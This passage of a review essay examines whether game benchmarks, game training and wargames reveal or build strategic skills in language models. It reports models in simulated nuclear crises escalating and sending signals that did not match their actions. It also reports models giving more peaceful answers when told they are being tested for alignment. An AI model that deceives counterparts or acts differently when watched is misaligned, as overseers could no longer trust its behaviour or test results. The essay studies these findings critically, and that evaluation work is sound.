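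The two intervals overlap too much to show whether hidden-role games draw on theory of mind in particular or reward whatever makes a model good at most tests. Comparing intervals is a crude method here, because both correlations come from the same ten models. A test that accounts for this does not settle the question either, since a gap as large as the one between 0.81 and 0.90 would arise by chance about a third of the time. The true uncertainty is probably greater still, because the ten models come from only three developers, and models from the same developer tend to share strengths and weaknesses.

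Another approach is to remove general ability first and see what relationship remains. Let *x* be a model's hidden-role rating, *y* its ToMBench score and *z* its MMLU-Pro score. The partial correlation between *x* and *y*, with *z* held fixed, is

(r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

In the scores that *SocialGym* published, ToMBench and MMLU-Pro correlate at 0.83. The hidden-role games correlate at 0.90 with ToMBench and 0.81 with MMLU-Pro. Controlling for MMLU-Pro, the partial correlation between the games and ToMBench is about 0.7, with a rough 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.93. With FANToM in place of ToMBench, the partial correlation is 0.83, with an interval from about 0.38 to 0.96. So the hidden-role games and the theory-of-mind tests do seem to measure something in common that MMLU-Pro doesn't.

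The same calculation can be reversed to estimate what general knowledge contributes when theory of mind is held fixed. MMLU-Pro's correlation with hidden-role ratings falls to about 0.24 with ToMBench fixed, but only to 0.75 with FANToM fixed. General knowledge seems to add either very little or a great deal, depending on which theory-of-mind test is used. MMLU-Pro is also an imperfect measure of general ability, so any correlation between theory-of-mind scores and hidden-role ratings that remains when it is held fixed may partly reflect general ability that MMLU-Pro missed.

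### Keeping a secret

Specific behaviour in the games shows a somewhat clearer pattern than winning does. In Chameleon, all the players except one know a secret word, and each has to give a clue that shows they know it without revealing it. In Spyfall, everyone but the spy knows a location. *SocialGym* measures how often models keep the word out of their clues in Chameleon and the location out of their public statements in Spyfall. These rates correlate at 0.85 and 0.91 with FANToM, but at only 0.34 to 0.51 with the two general-knowledge tests. They also correlate at 0.76 and 0.65 with PrivacyLens, which tests whether a model recognises when sharing private information is inappropriate.

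A valid measure of secret-keeping should produce this pattern, though with ten models the intervals still overlap. The pattern also depends on when the models reveal the secret. In Chameleon, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the secret word as their clue, but they named it in the discussion afterwards in 70% and 96% of their games, respectively. They did so while explaining whom they suspected and why, by showing how the clues fitted the word.

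Scores on a second privacy test, ConfAIde, barely correlated with keeping secrets in Spyfall (0.09) and correlated negatively with it in Chameleon (−0.32). The cause was a flaw in ConfAIde's scoring rule, which counted a leak whenever an answer named the person whose secret was at stake. The two larger Gemma models often named that person while explaining how their suggested reply protected the secret. Scoring only the suggested reply raised the correlations to 0.73 for Spyfall and 0.37 for Chameleon.

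Another experiment measured how much the hidden-role ratings depend on conversation. The same models replayed Werewolf without any discussion, and GPT-5-mini's villagers won 30% of their games instead of 96%. Replacing the discussion with a private turn to reason did not help, so the villagers had been winning because of what they told one another. The models kept nearly the same order without discussion (a correlation of 0.91), but the gap between the best and the worst shrank from 725 points to 232.

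### Games that disagree

Model rankings in hidden-role and social strategy games correlate with each other at 0.88. The other three families correlate much less with the overall ranking: 0.55 for normal-form games, 0.47 for bluffing games and 0.04 for economic games. If one strategic ability explained performance in all five families, they would rank the models in roughly the same order.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain this. *SocialGym* estimated how reliable each family's ranking is by splitting the family's games into random halves and comparing the results. If the families differed only by chance, the correlation with the overall ranking should be about 0.94 for normal-form games, 0.95 for bluffing games and 0.82 for economic games. Hidden-role games correlate with the overall ranking at 0.96, partly because they make up 43% of the games used to calculate it.

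The near-zero correlations for economic games are weak evidence because they come from only two games. GPT-5-mini was clearly the best of the ten models at these games, but the other nine scored within 64 points of each other, and the results could not reliably separate any two of them. A rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps between models, so it gives the order of those nine as much weight as GPT-5-mini's large lead. The interval around the correlation of −0.05 with MMLU-Pro runs from about −0.66 to 0.60, so the true correlation could be moderate.

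Some of the games leave little room for skill. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, playing at random is an equilibrium, so no strategy can beat a random player by much. The median model was only 10 points better than a random player in normal-form games, compared with 205 in hidden-role games. Rankings in the normal-form games are still fairly stable, so they must reflect some lasting trait of the models, but that trait may be a habit that happens to do well against the other nine models.

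Qwen3-1.7B, which came last overall, shows how a weak model can win. It ranked first in three games:

- In Sheriff of Nottingham, merchants carry goods past an inspector and may offer a bribe. Bags that came with a bribe held contraband 85% of the time, compared with 29% of the others. Qwen3-1.7B inspected 84% of the bribed bags, while GPT-5-mini usually took the money.
- In Insider, players ask yes-or-no questions to find a word, and then try to identify the one player who knew it all along. Qwen3-1.7B's questions were so poor that the insider often had to name the word itself, which gave it away.
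- In the Minority Game, players try to pick the less popular option, and choosing at random is again an equilibrium.

It is sensible to inspect the bags of people who offer bribes, whatever the reason. But the result in Insider is due more to bad questions than to any ability to read people.

In Bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split ten tokens. A rejected split gives both of them nothing, and whoever has more tokens after ten rounds wins. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half and won 56% of its games, while GPT-4o accepted 22% of such offers and won 76%. Accepting four tokens puts a player two behind, so refusing is the better way to win, but a player who simply wanted tokens would accept. In most real negotiations, a party that turns down a profitable deal because the other side would profit more is being spiteful or proud. The rating penalises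 GPT-5-mini for behaviour that may come from caring about its own payoff, so it is weak evidence of how well the model bargains.

Even within a hidden-role game, a model may play one side much better than the other. Models' ratings on the two sides differed by more than 100 points in 37 of the 60 combinations of model and game. In Resistance, of which Avalon is a variant, GPT-5-mini was the best of the ten models at playing against the hidden spies (1,296) but ranked in the middle as a spy (1,076). Qwen2.5-3B also ranked in the middle as a spy (1,050) but was the worst at playing against them (603). Resistance is evenly balanced when everyone plays at random, so these gaps come from the models and not from the rules.

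In another experiment, GPT-5-mini played copies of itself and wrote advice based on the results. Advice from the same game raised its rating by an average of 51 points across three hidden-role games (95% interval 16 to 90), mostly because it won 67% of its games as a werewolf instead of 37%. Advice from other games changed its rating by −13 points (−51 to 24). Qwen3-32B got worse when it used advice from other games. If the three games reward the same ability, neither model described it in a way that helped in an unfamiliar game.

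### Ten games and six rated skills

Google's Game Arena offers far more data. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 147,015 games among 39 models, up to November 2026. The ten games are chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, Lines of Action, poker, Bargaining, Dark Hex (a board game with hidden moves), Word Association (a team game similar to *Codenames*) and the Coin Game, in which teammates must cooperate without talking. They do not include Werewolf or Diplomacy.

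Fifteen experts rated how much each game requires each of six skills, on a scale from 0 to 5. The ratings for three of the games follow.

| Game | Planning | Tactics | Space | Beliefs | Social | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4.93 | 4.13 | 3.87 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Poker | 2.93 | 2.73 | 0.80 | 4.93 | 4.07 | 0.80 |
| Bargaining | 2.14 | 2.00 | 0.29 | 4.14 | 4.14 | 1.14 |

Plomecka and colleagues combined these ratings with the models' results to give each model a profile. In simplified form, a model's score for a skill is the average, over the games it played, of

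(how far its results were above average) × (how much the game demands that skill).

Experts rated poker highly for social reasoning, so a model that does well at poker gets a lot of credit for reasoning about beliefs and almost none for language. Nobody tested these skills separately, so a model that wins because it is good at calculating odds gets the same credit.

The profiles can show differences between models with almost equal overall ratings. In an earlier snapshot with 23 models, Claude Opus 5 was rated 247.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol 243.3, though with 39 models Sol's rating was 26 points lower than Opus 5's. Opus 5 has higher scores for planning, tactics and space, while Sol has higher scores for beliefs, social reasoning and language. When they played each other at checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes and Lines of Action, Opus 5 won 54 games and Sol won 13, with one draw. Sol won all eight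 of their chess games, 118 of 200 poker matches, and eight of the ten Bargaining games that did not end in a draw.

This difference matters to a developer worried about manipulation, but it doesn't show in the overall ratings. It may be partly a difference in effort. Opus 5 wrote roughly two to three times as much reasoning per turn as Sol in the four board games that Opus 5 won, and Sol wrote about twice as much as Opus 5 in poker and Bargaining. If Opus 5 reasoned for longer when negotiating, Sol might lose much of its advantage.

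Another weakness of the language scores is that only one of the ten games, Word Association, is rated high for language, and the 39-model results have no rating for Opus 5 in that game. Some of the expert ratings are also shaky, because only three experts knew the Coin Game well enough to rate it and only four knew Dark Hex well enough.

The published results allow a rough test of whether the games' skill ratings match how models perform. Poker and Bargaining are both rated high for beliefs and social reasoning, and chess is rated low. If those ratings are accurate, models' poker results should correlate more strongly with their Bargaining results than with their chess results. For the 28 models that played all three games, the rank correlation is about 0.39 between poker and Bargaining, 0.34 between poker and chess, and 0.50 between Bargaining and chess. These figures show no sign of a social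 ability that poker and Bargaining share and chess lacks, but each is uncertain by about 0.3 in either direction, and the models' Bargaining ratings are close together, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

A more basic limitation of the overall rating, which Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge, is the assumption that one number can describe a model's strength in every game. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest overall rating, 424, and came first in chess, checkers and Bargaining, but it came last of the 39 models in Dots and Boxes. Its overall rating implies that it should beat GPT-5.6 Luna about 86% of the time, yet the two have almost the same rating in Dots and Boxes. Gemini's profile is also near the maximum for all six skills because its successes in other games outweighed its failure in Dots and Boxes, even though the experts gave that game 4 out of 5 for planning, tactics and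 space.

The harness affects these ratings too. Between the two snapshots, Game Arena moved eight models to an updated harness, and their overall ratings rose by 21 to 101 points relative to those of models that had not changed, with Claude Opus 4.6 gaining the most. In the final table, about 101 points separate the 13th model from the 30th, so changing the harness can matter as much as changing the model. Correlations between games that share a harness may therefore partly reflect which models perform best with it.

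### Looking for the abilities behind the scores

Instead of asking experts which skills a game requires, researchers can try to infer the skills from the scores. *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) did this with eight models, a set of video games and 20 other benchmarks. All the games are for one player, so they involve planning but no bargaining or deception of real opponents. The method assumes that the score of model *i* on test *j* is approximately

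a_i1·w_j1 + a_i2·w_j2 + … ,

where each *a* is how much of some hidden ability the model has, and each *w* is how much the test depends on it. A computer finds the values that best reproduce the whole table of scores.

The analysis produced four abilities that roughly correspond to language and general knowledge, coding, puzzle-solving and physical reasoning. Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, drew on puzzle-solving and physical reasoning. Ace Attorney, a courtroom drama, drew mostly on language. *LMGAME-BENCH* concludes that games test combinations of abilities that other benchmarks test in isolation, which is consistent with the argument for using whole games as tests. But many different sets of abilities can reproduce the same table equally well, and the scores of only eight models do little to narrow down a set of four.

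A second analysis has the same problem. It used a formula to predict the models' rankings in each game from their scores in five areas, including mathematics and coding. The predictions correlated at 0.93 with the actual rankings in Sokoban, but the formula had six adjustable numbers and only eight models to fit, so a close match could easily arise by chance. Even with that many adjustable numbers, the correlation was only about 0.25 for the number puzzle 2048 and 0.30 for Super Mario Bros.

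Memorisation can also produce a correlation. In Ace Attorney, models whose answers most resembled fan-published transcripts tended to score higher. After the researchers disguised the names and reworded the text, this relationship disappeared, and the models' ranking instead followed the quality of their reasoning.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examines how to remove general ability when many more models are available. His data are results on text benchmarks, not games, but the problem is the same. Psychologists usually start from a latent factor model,

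x = Lf + e,

where *x* is the list of one model's test scores, *f* is its smaller list of hidden abilities, *L* records how strongly each test depends on each ability, and *e* is error. If two tests measure the same ability, both should have large entries for it in *L*, and a test of something else should have a small one. This turns the idea of a nomological network into something that researchers can check against scores.

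When applied to language models, the method tends to find one dominant factor. Kearns describes a 2024 study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, in which a single factor explained 65.6% of the variation in scores and the average correlation between tests was 0.73. This factor seems to partly reflect model size. Psychologists' methods don't account for parameter count because people have no equivalent.

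In Kearns's statistical model, an AI system's size influences its abilities, which influence its scores, with some error. This model removed the dominant factor and fitted the data better than the standard method. Its ability estimates also predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than those from a rival method based on size and performance. If the same were true of games, researchers could still find a strategic ability after accounting for size, and it could predict results in a game they had left out.

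Estimating such a model for strategic knowledge would require many AI models to play the games and take the separate tests. *SocialGym* gave the separate tests to only ten models, and Game Arena has 39 models but no separate tests of the six skills. Testing those 39 models on theory of mind, persuasion and general knowledge would cost little compared with the $1.4 million that Plomecka and colleagues report for the games. It would also narrow the interval around a correlation of 0.81 from 0.37–0.95 to about 0.66–0.90.

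## Training on games and testing elsewhere

Researchers can test what practice at a game does to a model by training it to play better and comparing it with the original on tasks that share no rules with the game. Correlations among existing models cannot show this, because the models differ in so many other ways. If the trained model does better on the other tasks, the game has probably exercised a skill they also require, but if it improves only at the game, it has learned something narrow.

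Whether training on a game improves a model's skill at other tasks is a separate question from whether the game measures the existing skill of a model that hasn't trained on it. A game could be a good test but poor training, or the reverse. Vocabulary tests, for example, are a good guide to how well people read, but memorising the words on one doesn't make someone a better reader.

### Three small games and a mathematics exam

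Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained five small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on tic-tac-toe, a tiny poker game called Kuhn Poker and a simple negotiation game. Each model played both sides, so its opponent improved as fast as it did. After each game, the training made the winner's responses more likely and the loser's less likely. Some roles have an advantage, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe, so the strength of each adjustment was

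A = R − b,

where R is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss) and b is a running average of results in that role. If the first player averages 0.4, a win counts for 0.6 and a loss for −1.4. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank to almost nothing.

The table gives the models' average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

| Model | Before | After |
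|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, text predictors that have not yet been trained as assistants. They gained far more than the other two, so the games may mostly have brought out abilities that ordinary training would have brought out anyway. According to *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026), researchers still disagree about whether this kind of training teaches new abilities or makes models use existing ones more often.

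Results in an unfamiliar game, Truth and Deception, also suggest that the gains were general. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model won 49.6% of its games. It won 82.8% after training on negotiation alone, and 79.9% after training on tic-tac-toe alone. An instruction-tuned model without the game training won 75.5%. Tic-tac-toe involves no lying, so most of the improvement probably came from more basic skills, such as following the rules and reasoning before answering.

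Training on Kuhn Poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on the eight tests to 43.4, nearly as much as training on all three games. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for habits that the model used in both games and mathematics late in training. It found the model working through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. This habit could help a system plan against people without giving it any knowledge of them.

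Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, worried that rewarding only wins would also teach shortcuts that are useless outside the game, such as "King beats Queen". They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same three games but had GPT-4 rate the reasoning in a sample of them. The adjustment became

A′ = A·φ + 0.2·ψ,

where φ runs from 0 for reasoning tied to the game to 1 for general reasoning, and ψ runs from −1 to 1 according to whether the reasoning deepened and adapted as the game went on. If A is 0.6, a win with general, developing reasoning can count for as much as 0.8. A win with repetitive reasoning about card ranks can count for −0.2, so the model learns to avoid it even though it won.

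The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 20%, or three more correct answers out of 30. Its score on a programming test rose by about ten percentage points. In the same experiments, SPIRAL's method lowered the score on another competition, the 2023 AMC, from 50% to 45%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. The amount of transfer evidently depends heavily on the details of training and testing.

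The evidence that shortcuts were a serious problem is weak. Five annotators rated how abstract the reasoning was in 50 games, on a scale from 1 to 5. The untrained model averaged 2.48, SPIRAL's method 3.24 and the new method 4.06, so SPIRAL's training on wins alone had already made the reasoning more abstract.

### Better at the game, worse elsewhere

*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example of narrow learning. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They also compared self-play with training against a fixed expert opponent. The following scores are for models trained only on tic-tac-toe, which moved first in games where the order matters.

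| Game | Trained by self-play | Trained against a fixed opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 75.3 | 88.0 |
| Connect Four | 30.7 | 20.4 |
| Small Hanabi | 50.5 | 34.9 |

The second model was better at tic-tac-toe, the game it had practised, but worse at the other two. A test on tic-tac-toe alone would have made it look like the stronger player overall. A model trained on Kuhn Poker against a fixed opponent scored zero in every other game, perhaps because it could no longer produce usable moves.

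Self-play on all three games had mixed effects outside games. The model's average on seven mathematics and knowledge tests rose from 60.7 to 62.8, but its score on GPQA's science questions fell from 39.4 to 34.9. Average gains were larger when several copies of the model worked together. Average scores rose from 72.5 to 76.0 when the copies debated the answer, and from 79.1 to 82.2 when they cooperated. In the debates, the copies were also less likely to ignore each other or stray from the task.

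This is some evidence that games teach models to work with others. Yuan and colleagues also say that competitive games help more in debates and cooperative games help more in teamwork, but their results only partly support this. In the cooperative system, the model trained on poker, a competitive game, had the same average score as the one trained on Hanabi, a cooperative game.

### From one strategic game to another

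Other games are more like the training games than mathematics is, but they test strategic knowledge more directly. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained two models on two language games. In one, a speaker names features of an object, one at a time, until a listener can pick it out. In the other, an attacker tries to trick a defender into saying a secret word, and the defender tries to identify the word first. The models first imitated dialogues and then learned from self-play. Ordinary self-play methods improve each player against its partner's current behaviour, whereas this one adds a term that anticipates how the partner will learn in response.

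The models then played seven other games, including an auction and a division of money. Llama-3-8B's average score rose from about 51.5 to 60.1, and Qwen3-14B's from 57.7 to 64.3. The published average for the untrained Qwen model is 51.5, but its seven scores average 57.7, so the gain is about half as large as it appears. Two games, splitting a restaurant bill and deciding whether to visit a bar that may be crowded, accounted for more than three quarters of Qwen's total gain. About half of Qwen's gain had already appeared after the imitation stage, which used dialogues mostly from stronger models.

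The kind of game also seemed to matter. Training Qwen to imitate play in two guessing games that require little thought about an opponent lowered its average to about 55. The same training raised Llama's average, but by less than training on the two strategic games did.

A skill learned on small games can weaken on larger games of the same kind. Before training, Nie and colleagues' model did badly on random payoff tables. They then trained it on solved games with two or three actions per player and tested it on larger ones, again accepting an answer if its exploitability was low.

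| Actions per player | First answer passed | Best of four answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 84% | 97% |
| 5 | 33% | 61% |
| 7 | 12% | 32% |

The untrained model had passed in only 2% of games with five actions, so the training helped with games larger than any in its training. But with 12 actions, the trained model passed in only about 1% of games.

Nie and colleagues tested whether the trained model failed on games with 12 relevant actions because the problems were longer. They expanded three-action games to 12 actions by adding options that a sensible player would rule out. The model still passed in 95% of these games, so it could discard many bad options, and its difficulty was in balancing 12 that all mattered. Success in a small, simple conflict may therefore be a poor guide to success in a larger one.

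### Social skills and the missing experiment

Rewarding a model only for winning works poorly in hidden-role games. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) first tried this in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*. In Werewolf, the model's average reward rose as high as 0.88 during training but ended at about 0.38. A win depends on so many players' choices that the model gets little information about which of its own choices helped.

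Rewarding particular skills worked better. In one Avalon task, other players voted on a proposed team before and after reading a model's message, and the model was rewarded for moving the vote in a chosen direction. All five models improved by 11 to 21 percentage points. The researchers then trained models on complete games, rewarding them for identifying hidden roles and influencing votes but not for winning. In six-player Werewolf, the trained side's win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. In the nine-player version, a trained model playing the villagers won 72% to 96% of its games, depending on which of nine models played the wolves.

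Zhang and colleagues conclude that wins are often more useful for testing whether a model has combined its skills than as the only signal for teaching them. This supports testing on whole games, although the model learned the skills from separate rewards. Training on tests of separate skills can also teach narrow habits. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games* cites a 2026 study by Sarangi and Salam, in which training small models on theory-of-mind questions helped them with similar questions but not when the task's structure changed.

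All of these opponents were language models. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) tested their models with people, but in the same game the models had practised. GPT-3.5 negotiated with copies of itself over books, hats and balls. After each round of 500 games, the researchers trained it on the games with above-average scores. Its average score with people rose from 0.8 to 4.9 out of 10.

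Most of this improvement came from reaching valid agreements more often. The model reached a deal in 13.3% of its games with people before training and 76.5% after, and a game without a deal scores zero. The average score per deal rose from about 6.0 points to 6.4, calculated by dividing the overall averages by these shares. The model had learned to follow the rules and stop inventing items, but Liao and colleagues found no sign that it had learned negotiating tactics.

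No published study appears to have trained a language model on a strategy game and then tested whether it became better at persuading people, negotiating with them outside the game or deceiving them in a realistic setting. Some researchers have trained models directly on persuasion. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that a small Llama model became much more persuasive, but the listener was another Llama model. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to write persuasive messages and tested them in four hidden-role games.

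It would not be hard to run the missing experiment, in which a model trained on Werewolf and the same model without that training would each negotiate with people who did not know which one they faced. Researchers would also need a third version, trained for as long on something unrelated, such as mathematics, because any extra training might make a small model more coherent and therefore more persuasive.

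### Chess lessons and Civilization players

Studies of people show why that third version matters. In a 2016 review, the psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 studies of chess lessons for schoolchildren. The lessons appeared to raise test scores by an average of 0.34 standard deviations (0.38 for mathematics and 0.25 for reading), enough to move a typical pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. But none of the studies randomly assigned pupils to three groups, with one learning chess, one doing another new activity and one doing neither, so the benefit may have come from extra attention or excitement. A large randomised trial in English primary schools, published the same year, found practically no effect on mathematics a year after the lessons ended.

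Alexander Simons and colleagues used Civilization to study the other question, whether a score reveals existing skill. They had 40 business students play the game against one another and take assessments of managerial skills. Students with higher scores tended to be better at problem-solving and at organising and planning. With only 40 people, however, a correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.56. General intelligence could also explain success at both the game and the assessments.

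These findings may not carry over to language models. A child might have 30 hours of chess lessons, while SPIRAL's training used about 51,000 samples of play and could alter every parameter of the model. A little practice at almost anything may also bring out abilities that a base model gained in pretraining but rarely uses, and children have no close equivalent. On the other hand, narrow practice can make a model lose abilities, as happened with the model trained on poker that failed at every other game, whereas chess lessons do not make children forget other games.

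### What an untrained model's score can reveal

A game could still be a useful test even if training on it didn't improve performance on other tasks. If practising Werewolf improved only Werewolf, a model that played it well without practice would still have got its skill from something else, and might be able to use that skill in other tasks. Correlations between game scores and scores on other tasks, among models that haven't trained on the game, are uncertain but more relevant to this possibility than training experiments are.

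Even if training on a game improved another skill, that would not make the game a good test of that skill. Training on Kuhn Poker improved models' mathematics, but a mathematics exam is a better measure of mathematical ability.

A score is much easier to interpret when the tester knows how the model was trained. Cicero's designers trained it to play Diplomacy, so its wins are little evidence of skill at anything else. The same results from a general model with no special training would be more worrying. Developers do not always publish what they trained their models on. A model trained on many games may have learned general skills, game-specific ones or both.

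Separate tests can also miss skill that a model already has. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compared OpenAI's o3 with people as persuaders. o3 did worse than people in a tightly controlled task that required persuaders to work out the other side's hidden knowledge and wishes. In two more realistic experiments, it persuaded human targets at least as well as people did, though it appealed less often to what the targets thought or wanted. A developer who relied on the controlled task would have underestimated o3's ability to influence people.

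## Crisis simulations, real ventures and deployed agents

The experiments with o3 measured a model's influence on people, but most evidence about strategic behaviour in serious settings is less direct. Researchers simulate nuclear crises because they can't safely test models in real ones. Others have asked models to forecast real business results, or have let them deal with customers and voters. These studies can show whether game scores predict anything outside the games only if they test models that have also played the games, and they rarely do.

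### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a race for mineral deposits, a test of alliances and the fear of a first strike.

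Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, publicly signalled an intention, and then chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Each model had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The software assigned each option a number, such as 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a tactical nuclear strike and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, but the models saw only descriptions of the options.

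| Model | Record without a deadline | Record with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Actions that matched the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% | 50% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

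GPT-5.2 usually held back and lost in open-ended games, but it escalated sharply and usually won when a deadline was approaching. A difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and the two sets of games also had different stories and a different mix of opponents. Still, an evaluator who saw only the open-ended games would have thought GPT-5.2 much more restrained than it was. The overall ranking is weaker evidence. Claude won eight of its 12 games against other models, which gives a 95% interval of about 35% to 90% for its true win rate.

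### Signals and actions

Payne describes Claude as building trust at low stakes and exploiting it later. Of its actions below 200 on the scale, 84% matched its signals, while 70% of those between 200 and 500 went further than it had signalled.

The scale probably produces part of this pattern. An action counted as a match if it was within 50 points of the signal. The conventional options are so close together that a model could signal border incursions (50), launch all-out conventional war (100) and still count as honest. Most adjacent nuclear options are at least 75 points apart, so a difference of one step usually counted as a mismatch.

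Players also had little chance to use signals to deceive each other about the current move because, according to the detailed rules, they saw each other's signals only on the following turn, alongside the actions. A false signal could affect a player's reputation but could not hide an attack already under way.

One of the main examples of deception was an accident caused by the simulation software. After 18 turns of mostly restrained play, GPT-5.2 signalled a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes and chose that same campaign. The software then replaced its choice with a more extreme one, so the recorded action was strategic nuclear war. To represent the confusion of war, the software made such replacements at random for 5% to 15% of nuclear-level actions.

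### Whether the models or the rules escalated

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that these accidents could only make an action more aggressive. They happened 46 times and caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars, both attributed to GPT-5.2. An accident could also turn a nuclear threat into a tactical strike, so some tactical strikes may also have been accidental.

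The scoring rewarded escalation as well. Territory shifted towards whichever side had chosen the higher-numbered action, in proportion to the gap, and a side that got far enough ahead won outright. Concessions had negative numbers, so making one left a side with less territory than standing still would have. The models could not see the numbers, but they could see the territory change each turn, so their refusal to make concessions may show only that they were trying to win. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of strategic nuclear war, in a scenario where players were told that success required "decisive nuclear action".

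In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) saw something similar in their own wargame. AI players in a border dispute avoided war when they set their own goals, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives cause escalation, but they ran each version only a few times. Their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, which may explain some of the difference from Payne's results.

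Objectives can't be the whole explanation, because models with the same objectives behaved differently. In the alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini threatened each other's cities within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) also tested GPT-5.2, along with seven other models, on single decisions. International-relations experts wrote 76 escalation scenarios in which a model advised a real nuclear-armed state and chose either not to escalate or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. The models threatened nuclear force in 8% to 22% of their answers, but none chose to use it in more than 1.9%.

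This figure is a rate per decision, while 20 in 21 is the share of games with at least one nuclear strike, so the two can't be compared directly. The games averaged about 31 decisions each. If every decision independently carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one strike. At 11%, which the LessWrong critique gives as the highest rate for any model in Payne's games, about 97% would. The models still used nuclear weapons more readily in the games, but the difference is much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

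Models' single decisions can also be inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Nuclear threats and strikes made up 31% of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Of all the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro most often chose not to escalate, but this restraint did not carry over to arms control, where it rejected cooperation 69% of the time. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

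In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), twenty models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, given the chance of success, public support, casualties and cost. Their average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when a single sentence was changed so that the prompt began "You are tested for alignment with human values", and every model's own average fell. The models mostly gave less weight to the chance of winning and to public support, and did not clearly give more weight to civilian deaths. Some may have interpreted the sentence as a request to be peaceful rather than as information that they were being observed. Either way, a score from an announced test would be a poor guide to what the same model would advise in ordinary use.

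### Another game, or a step towards the world

Most of sceptics' objections to Diplomacy also apply to simulated crises, which have fixed options, a stated way to win and no real casualties. If an AI system's strategic behaviour were the same in a board game and a nuclear crisis simulation, that would show only that it carries over between games.

Even that evidence is weak. In *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary of the research, the three model families seem to behave much as they did in an earlier tournament of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, with GPT trusting, Claude flexible and Gemini ruthless. But the earlier tournament used older models, and random guessing would match all three families to the right descriptions one time in six. GPT's record of cooperation also did not predict how it would behave under a deadline.

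Comparing models with people would be more useful than comparing one game with another. Jensen and colleagues cite a simulated conflict between the United States and China in which models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national-security experts. But people in a wargame also know it is a game, and there has been no nuclear war between great powers to compare their decisions with.

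### Forecasting real ventures

Business outcomes are easier to observe. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, studied 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter in autumn 2025. All had launched after the models' training data ended, and nobody yet knew how much they would raise. The researchers wrote an anonymized summary of each project, about 500 words long, and registered every forecast before the results came in.

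Each of 19 models compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, and picked the one it expected to raise more money. Counting these choices gave a complete ranking. Together, 346 managers recruited online made the same comparisons, with each manager making three. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on camera without digital help.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
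|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

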